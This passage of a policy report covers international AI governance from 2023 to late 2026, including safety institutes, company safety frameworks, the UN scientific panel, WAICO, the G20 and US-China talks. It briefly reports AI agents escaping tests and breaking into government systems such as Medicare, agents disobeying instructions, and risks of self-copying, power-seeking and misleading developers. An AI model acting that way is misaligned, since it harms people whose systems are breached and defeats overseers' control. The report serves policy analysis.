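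These findings are modest, but any agreement with thresholds would depend on them. If two governments agreed that no company may release a model above a certain score, but their institutes measured the score differently, each could in good faith accuse the other of cheating.

In 2025, the British and American institutes and the international network of institutes all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the British government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December.

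The institutes kept testing models under their new names, but the names reflected a change in what some governments wanted from the testing. The American centre, for example, has published the weaknesses it found in DeepSeek's models. Such results are useful to anyone who might use the models, but they also help American companies sell their own. An institute that serves its country's competitive aims will find it harder to persuade a rival country to share data. The network began without China in any case, so its joint tests have left out one of the two countries that matter most.

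### Scientists agree on what is known

Bengio's report became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Around 100 experts contributed to the first edition, and 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The writers had final say over the content. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects such as those on jobs, and made no policy recommendations.

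The report is useful partly because it records disagreement among experts. On loss of control, for example, the first edition said that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. A minister who reads this cannot claim that scientists have either dismissed the danger or proved it. The report is separate from the one by the United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs, which the next section covers.

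The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) deals with what scientists should study next. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore that April, including researchers from leading American companies and from Chinese universities. They divided safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems once they are running.

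The participants also argued that competitors can gain from sharing some of this work. Aircraft makers, for instance, compete for customers, but all of them suffer when a crash frightens passengers. AI companies could share the kinds of safety work that, as Blomquist and colleagues pointed out, would do little to make their rivals' systems more capable. The consensus shows that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a research agenda, but no government signed it and it doesn't commit anyone to fund the research.

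### How many companies kept their Seoul promises?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more exact than anything that states promised. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and ten other companies signed them on the first day in Seoul. China's government stayed off both of the summit's lists, but a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the sixteen. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which each company would do the following:

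1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them.
3. Set out how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one.
4. Refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.
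5. Publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit, and report publicly on how it was carrying out its promises.

Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* that the commitments were a voluntary deal secured by the British and South Korean governments. Bengio welcomed them as a step forward but thought regulation would have to follow.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An earlier version showed that 11 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, IBM and Samsung had produced something less than a framework, and the other seven had published neither. METR counted 12 (60%) in a later version, after the American chipmaker Nvidia published a framework. Those 12 include ten of the original sixteen signatories.

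The six companies on that list still without a framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of them are Chinese, and no Chinese signatory had published a framework. But Chinese companies had signed similar commitments at home, so the lack of published frameworks may reflect their publishing habits more than their practices. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, a problem that publication was meant to solve.

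Publishing a document is also the easiest part of the promise. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, concluded that most of the original signatories had not met every part of it. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them, although Meta and xAI had at least published a framework or a draft.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most thorough check in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

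Many of the low marks came from vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although setting limits was central to the Seoul promise. Most wrote almost nothing about looking for unforeseen dangers, and on loss of control they mainly described research they hoped to do. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly justifying the changes, despite promising in Seoul to explain them publicly.

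The scores need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the approach behind the criteria, and young industries rarely meet the standards of aviation. Their best answer to this last point is that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

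Lawmakers have begun to build on the commitments. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to fine a company for not pausing if its framework says only that it may consider a pause.

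### Lasting cooperation or a lost purpose?

Supporters of the summits have a reasonable case. Before Bletchley no government had an institute for testing frontier AI, and by the end of 2024 ten members had formed a network of such institutes. The network continued its joint tests after the American election and moved on to harder subjects. Scientists have produced two full editions of a report that governments asked for. Europe and California are turning some of the companies' voluntary promises into law. All this happened without a treaty, and if governments had insisted on binding limits, the summits might have ended after one meeting.

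Critics can answer that the summits were supposed to deal with a danger the participants themselves had called catastrophic. Models have become far more capable since 2023, while the language of the declarations has become weaker. Governments planned to set thresholds but did not produce them. By 2026, the declaration had to leave out risks entirely for both Washington and Beijing to endorse it.

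The two accounts mostly describe different groups. The technical cooperation relies on about ten governments, most of which attended the smaller meeting on the second day at Bletchley. It has continued as political priorities changed because it is cheap and serves each member's own interests. The declarations now cover some 90 governments and organisations but commit them to very little. Technical work can prepare for limits on AI, but testers have no authority to impose them.

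The Medicare breach tested both. Australia and the United States had signed the Seoul annex, which lists monitoring AI incidents and sharing information about models among the steps that members "may" take, and OpenAI had signed the company commitments. Australia's AI Safety Institute still learned of the breach only three months later. OpenAI's delay did not break a clear promise, because the companies had undertaken to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their "home governments", and the text includes no duty to warn a foreign government whose systems a model has entered. The network let Australian and American experts compare tests, but it did not entitle Australia to be told about an accident.

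### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028. The Geneva summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, an annual United Nations event on practical uses of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The budget is about 6 million Swiss francs.

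The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants ministers for AI to attend instead of heads of state because he expects this to make the discussions more concrete. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), he wants the summit to attract AI companies to Switzerland and to advance international cooperation with as little regulation as possible. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he called it a good sign that the big American companies were choosing to slow down. The intended result is another joint declaration, which governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. Linking two summits in this way would at least be new, since the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds lapsed when the next host had other priorities.

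Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported that members of the Swiss parliament from all six political groups have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. In October 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said that his government was still refining the summit's themes, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). If the government accepts the parliamentarians' request, ministers could start with the thresholds that 27 countries planned in Seoul, or with a duty to warn a foreign government when an AI agent breaks into its systems, and anyone could check afterwards whether they had agreed on either.

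## What role has the United Nations taken, and who opposes it?

The United Nations (UN) studies AI and gives every state a place to discuss it, but it doesn't regulate AI developers. Since 2024 its General Assembly, in which each of the 193 members has one vote, has passed several resolutions on AI, appointed a scientific panel and set up regular meetings of governments. The United States voted against appointing the panel and rejects any global regulator. China wants the UN to take the lead, but has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

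### Two resolutions and a compact

In March 2024 the United States proposed the General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, number 78/265, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that would help countries develop. China proposed another in July. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries supported China's resolution, which stressed equality and mutual benefit and called on the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI.

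The American and Chinese resolutions in the General Assembly were both about development, and both left out military AI. The United States saw AI that people could not trust as the main obstacle, so it asked governments for safeguards and respect for human rights. China was concerned mainly with unequal access and asked for help with skills and technology. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Neither was binding, and a government could consistently support both.

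In September 2024, governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a global dialogue on how to govern it. Governments took another eleven months to settle the details in resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records what the main groups wanted from the resolution. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said developing countries had been flexible in the talks but still insisted on capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, cared most about the panel's scientific independence and about including people from outside government in the dialogue.

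Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, is unimpressed by the results. He writes that these initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### What the panel can do

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres then submitted 40 names to the General Assembly. According to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), most members are AI experts, but some come from other fields, such as Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and now co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. Two members are American and two are Chinese. All members serve in a personal capacity, for terms that end in February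 2029.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, which it presents to governments at the Global Dialogue. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a developer's test results, so it depends largely on what companies and governments choose to publish.

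Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and overlaps with the UN panel's report. The older safety report is about risk, while the UN panel covers seven fields, including health, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel answers to all UN members, rather than to the 30 countries that advise on the safety report. This breadth makes the panel more useful to a government with no AI industry, but leaves it less room to cover any one danger.

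The panel published its first, preliminary report in July 2026, and a full one is due in 2027. Guterres did not want governments to wait for the full report. "We can no longer say we did not know", he said at the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

### The vote on the panel

The United States requested a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

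The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said that her government would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

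Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation, because of his close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia, China and many developing countries. Britain supported the panel but, according to the United Nations, said its members should agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing these rules would partly address Lovelace's complaint about transparency, but it would not explain why Guterres chose these 40 people over the other candidates.

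The charge of overreach is weak against a body that summarises research, though it would be more serious against a UN agency that licensed models. The fear of authoritarian influence deserves more attention, because the whole panel has to agree on the report and a few members could try to soften it. But the first report warned that AI might lead to catastrophe and that agents sometimes disobey their instructions. A government that wanted to protect its own developers would be unlikely to ask for those warnings.

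### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. In Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, the co-chairs listed the planned themes as AI's opportunities and implications, the digital divide, safety, human rights, and interoperability (making different countries' rules work together). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called the event a "dialogue of dialogues", meaning that it would connect existing efforts rather than replace them.

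Guterres gave the meeting four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree must never be allowed. Capacity has the most definite plans. In a speech published by the United Nations, he said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and exchange network, and he was about to recommend a global fund.

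IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, said participants in the Dialogue emphasised cooperation based on science, but it reported no new commitments by states. The next Dialogue is planned for New York in May 2027.

Military uses of AI are outside the Dialogue's mandate. The General Assembly deals with them separately, through its committee on disarmament. This division made it easier to include every state, but it complicates discussion of shared risks. If an agent escaped from a company's test and shut down foreign hospitals, governments could discuss the accident at the Dialogue, but they would have to discuss it elsewhere if the agent had escaped from an army's test, even though the hospitals would need the same help.

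### The Security Council hears from the developers

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Council first met on AI in 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse". Arab News reports that Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state under President Biden, chaired another meeting in 2024. The US government's hostility to UN work on AI is therefore quite recent.

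France convened the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach. During the meeting, Australia's prime minister was elsewhere in New York, telling reporters about the Medicare breach.

Bengio told the Council that AI agents had recently taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for licensing frontier AI. Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission for its most advanced models.

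Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He wanted governments that answer to their people, not laboratories in San Francisco alone, to make the most important decisions. He recalled that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, but he was vague about what they should agree on now.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he asked for:

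- an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons
- common standards for testing models
- better ways to evaluate models and verify what they can do
- an international system for reporting serious safety incidents

States have already banned biological weapons, so the first of these would add little unless it came with the checks that the 1972 convention lacks. Common tests would build on the safety institutes' joint exercises. An international system for reporting incidents is the easiest of the four to agree on, because states already have a model in the 1986 nuclear accident convention and it would not require anyone to slow down.

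The governments gave very different answers. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were telling governments not to leave the prevention of disaster to them, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Borenstein and Peltz reported that Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards for safe development (*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

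China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused certain large powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He presumably meant the United States.

The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. According to The Business Times, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global structures. Kratsios said "You cannot govern technology you do not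 understand", and that international bodies should share best practices and help countries build their own expertise.

Kratsios has a point, since few governments have the staff to judge a frontier model, and a regulator without such staff would have to trust the companies. But the UN created its scientific panel to improve governments' understanding of AI, and the United States voted against it.

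The United States objects to global bodies that might one day tell American companies what to do, but it supports some other kinds of cooperation. In the same week, it agreed with China to set up an incident channel, and earlier in the month it had persuaded the G20 to endorse a set of AI principles. The United States holds a veto on the Security Council, so the Council cannot impose AI rules without U.S. consent.

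### China's own organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The number of signatories later rose to 38. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 of them in August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The list includes Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

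WAICO's members want to make AI available to all, cooperate without discrimination, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks together. The organisation would train people, match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, encourage open-source software, and try to align its members' rules and technical standards. Like the Dialogue, it covers only civilian AI.

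A council of all members will decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Members will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. With the council's approval, the organisation may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as this does not distort its purposes.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Magliveras thinks this could cause trouble, because two members are a quorum in an organisation of three, so two governments could make decisions in the name of a world body. China ratified first, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026)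 wrote that the agreement would come into force on 26 November, but it gave the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. Unless a third state has ratified unnoticed, WAICO does not yet legally exist.

WAICO will be independent of the UN, though its founders present it as supporting the UN. Its agreement refers to the UN Charter and lists convergence with the UN's work on AI among its tasks. Guterres attended the signing. At the conference that followed, he called the organisation a "natural development" of the initiative Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said a handful of countries or companies could not be allowed to govern AI.

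Some observers expect China to use WAICO to influence the UN. Magliveras suggests that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly ignore them in its discussions. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies, notes that most of WAICO's members have limited technical capabilities and wonders whether they will adopt standards that China wrote. They could do so without any pressure, just as the White House expects American standards to spread with American AI.

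WAICO's value in managing shared risks depends on what it does first. It could give dozens of governments the skills to monitor their networks and respond to incidents. It is a poor place to agree on limits for frontier models, because only one of the two leading AI countries is a member.

### The G20 chooses a lighter touch

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United States and China are both members, but the group's statements on AI have depended heavily on which country holds the presidency. South Africa hosted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the summit declaration treated AI mainly as a means of development and called for help for countries with little digital capacity. The United States did not attend the summit or join the declaration.

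The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and made deregulation one of its priorities. In early September 2026, ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed a non-binding American text called the Carolina Principles. Under the principles, as Eastland describes them in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, governments should make rules for each sector separately, avoid creating new regulators for AI, work more closely with companies when vetting new technology, and consider what is lost by delaying a useful product.

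American officials announced that every G20 member, including China and Russia, had agreed. This is probably true only of the members that were invited, since Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* had reported that the United States would exclude South Africa's government from all meetings during the American presidency of the G20.

China and the European Union accepted the principles, which is a little surprising, but the ministers' joint declaration helps explain why. As quoted in El Universal's *EU propone al G20 marco para impulsar la IA*, the ministers state that sector-based and risk-based approaches can support policy "when appropriate", and they preserve each country's sovereignty over new technologies. That wording lets the EU keep its AI Act and China keep its own rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still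 warned at the meeting about attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. They may not agree on a joint text covering every issue. Their foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in Atlanta in October, though Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, blamed the wars between countries at the meeting.

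If the leaders adopt the principles, Britain will begin its presidency with a G20 text that discourages new AI regulators. Britain endorsed that text three weeks before Miliband promised to seek global safety standards. The two positions are compatible because existing national bodies could apply a common standard. But Britain would have to persuade the American government, which says it does not want to be constrained.

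### A divided vote in November

On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution in support of the panel and the Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly will vote in December.

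The draft confirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and says that a few companies and states should not monopolise the technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries had resisted the passages on sharing technology and were using tricks to postpone important decisions. His account of his opponents' motives is weak evidence of why 57 states voted against the draft, and some may have objected more to who wrote it than to its contents.

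In February, 117 states, including most Western governments, had voted to appoint the panel. The November result suggests that support for a shared scientific body can break down once a resolution adds claims about who should have the technology, but it does not mean that those governments have changed their minds about the panel.

### Everybody, or only those who matter most?

No existing body combines broad membership, both leading AI powers and a willingness to set limits.

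| Body | United States | China | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Opposes them | Supports them | Assess the science and discuss it |
| UN Security Council | Has a veto | Has a veto | Make binding decisions, if nobody vetoes them |
| G20 | Member | Member | Agree on non-binding principles |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder | Train officials and align standards |
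| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Outside | Compare tests of models |

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, complains that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams and that the Security Council's permanent members still reflect the world of 1945. Slow procedures are a real problem when AI models change within months. The complaint about membership matters less for frontier AI, because the permanent members include the United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models.

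Large groups also find it hard to agree on demanding rules. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a strict rule, independently of the others. Ten governments would all accept it about 60% of the time, but the chance that 193 would is about one in 20,000. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds would be better, but negotiators who need unanimous consent usually get it by removing whatever any government objects to. The General Assembly can avoid this by voting, as it did on the panel. But its resolutions do not bind the countries that vote against them, and in February those included the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry.

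This favours starting with a small group of countries for limits on frontier development. The group would have to include the United States and China, but few others at first. *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, makes a related case for cooperating in one field at a time instead of seeking broad agreement on principles. It draws on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China does not belong to the OECD or NATO, so the paper's evidence is stronger on cooperation among Western countries than on cooperation with China.

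Countries outside a small group bear part of the risk but have no say in how much of it is acceptable, and more efficient procedures cannot fix this. Two governments that wanted to keep racing could agree on a generous limit and leave everyone else exposed. Outsiders may also suspect that the rules exist to protect the leaders' position. An account linked to China's state broadcaster made this accusation in September, saying that the United States was using safety boundaries to control the technology.

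The number of states that should take part therefore depends on the task. A limit on training the most powerful models needs only the few states that could break it, though others should be able to question whether it is strict enough. A duty to warn needs every state, because an escaped agent could enter a network in any country. A scientific assessment can also easily cover every state, and those that need it most are the ones that could not produce their own. The panel already does this work without American support, but it cannot replace data from American companies if Washington discourages them from helping.

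## How have the United States and China handled AI risk between them?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading AI models, so other countries' safety depends heavily on what these two governments agree to. Since 2023 they have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. The channel was still not working in mid-November 2026. Scientists from the two countries have agreed on much more, but they do not speak for their governments.

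### What the scientists asked for

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio started them in 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two colleagues from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement:

- **Ditchley Park, England, October 2023.** Governments should make developers register their most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
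- **Beijing, March 2024.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about any of this.
- **Venice, September 2024.** Developers should have to show that their models stay within the red lines. (This was also the meeting that called AI safety a global public good.)
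- **Shanghai, July 2025.** Governments should agree on red lines that others can verify, and developers should prove a model safe before they deploy it.

The Beijing list is the most specific, but even its red lines are hard to apply. For example, the Hugging Face breach may not count as a seriously damaging cyberattack because it did little damage.

There is some evidence that officials listened. The organisers say that senior Chinese officials joined the scientists on the second day in Beijing and responded warmly to the red lines. Xue Lan, who took part in that meeting, heads a committee that advises China's government on AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned of AI systems copying themselves and seeking power, much as the Beijing statement had. But Western researchers had discussed these dangers for years, so the warnings could have come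 from elsewhere. There is even less evidence that the statements changed any decision in Washington.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held another unofficial dialogue since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early rounds, which dealt with military AI and the safety of nuclear command systems. The two governments later made a statement on that subject, but the United States had already adopted the same position for its own forces in 2022. The talks may have helped mainly by giving Chinese experts time to consider an idea that Beijing was not yet ready to discuss officially.

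### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed AI risk with each other on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not make the pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command that press reports had predicted.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for one day of talks on AI risk, which had taken six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

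Neither government has fully explained why the Geneva talks stalled, but the two sides had come to discuss different things. American officials had announced in advance that they would not negotiate over their controls on technology, which were China's main grievance. Yang was a specialist in relations with America, not in AI, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting largely as diplomacy. In August 2024, less than three months before the American election, China's government said a second round would follow "at an appropriate time".

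Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement has no means of verification. It covers only the decision to launch, so either country may still use AI to interpret radar signals, choose targets or advise a president who has only minutes to respond.

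Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he proposes adding detailed risk assessments and red lines to the Lima agreement and bringing in Britain, France and Russia.

### The return to talks

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for the next year and a half. In early 2026, some well-connected Chinese experts called for a new start. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

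That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how quickly a model could find serious flaws in widely used software. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, cited Mythos in an essay published on 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in China. CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Mythos probably made talks more urgent, but neither government has said it was the reason for them.

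During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. He wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

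Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by about 10 July, but they began in September. China's commerce ministry announced that the first dialogue had taken place during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side.

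When AI is part of the trade talks, senior officials whom both presidents trust discuss it at regular meetings, but disputes over tariffs can also disrupt discussions of AI safety. If the trade talks collapsed, the governments might stop discussing AI accidents just as they became more suspicious of each other.

### What the leaders agreed in September

Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that week.

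The United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel is intended to stop a serious incident from escalating, and the dialogue would meet again by November. InfoCom noted that the American announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it covered or what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

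The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese site ifeng put "super intelligence" in quotation marks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), which covered Bessent's plans in November.

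Tseng (2026), in the Epoch Times story *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, traces the American usage to a September executive order. In November, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and explained in a footnote that some of them still say "artificial intelligence" instead.

The difference in terms has not stopped the talks, but it could cause trouble in a written agreement. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use it for something far more advanced. A government that wanted to hide an accident could claim that the system involved was not advanced enough to be covered. A definition listing the systems and incidents covered would prevent this, even if the two sides used different names.

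### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

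In the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries and spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". Bessent offered to share ways of testing models, a small concession for the United States, but did not offer to delay a model or give up any of the American lead.

Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and extended the limits in 2023 after the chipmaker Nvidia designed products that fell just below them. Trump relaxed part of the system in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese buyers.

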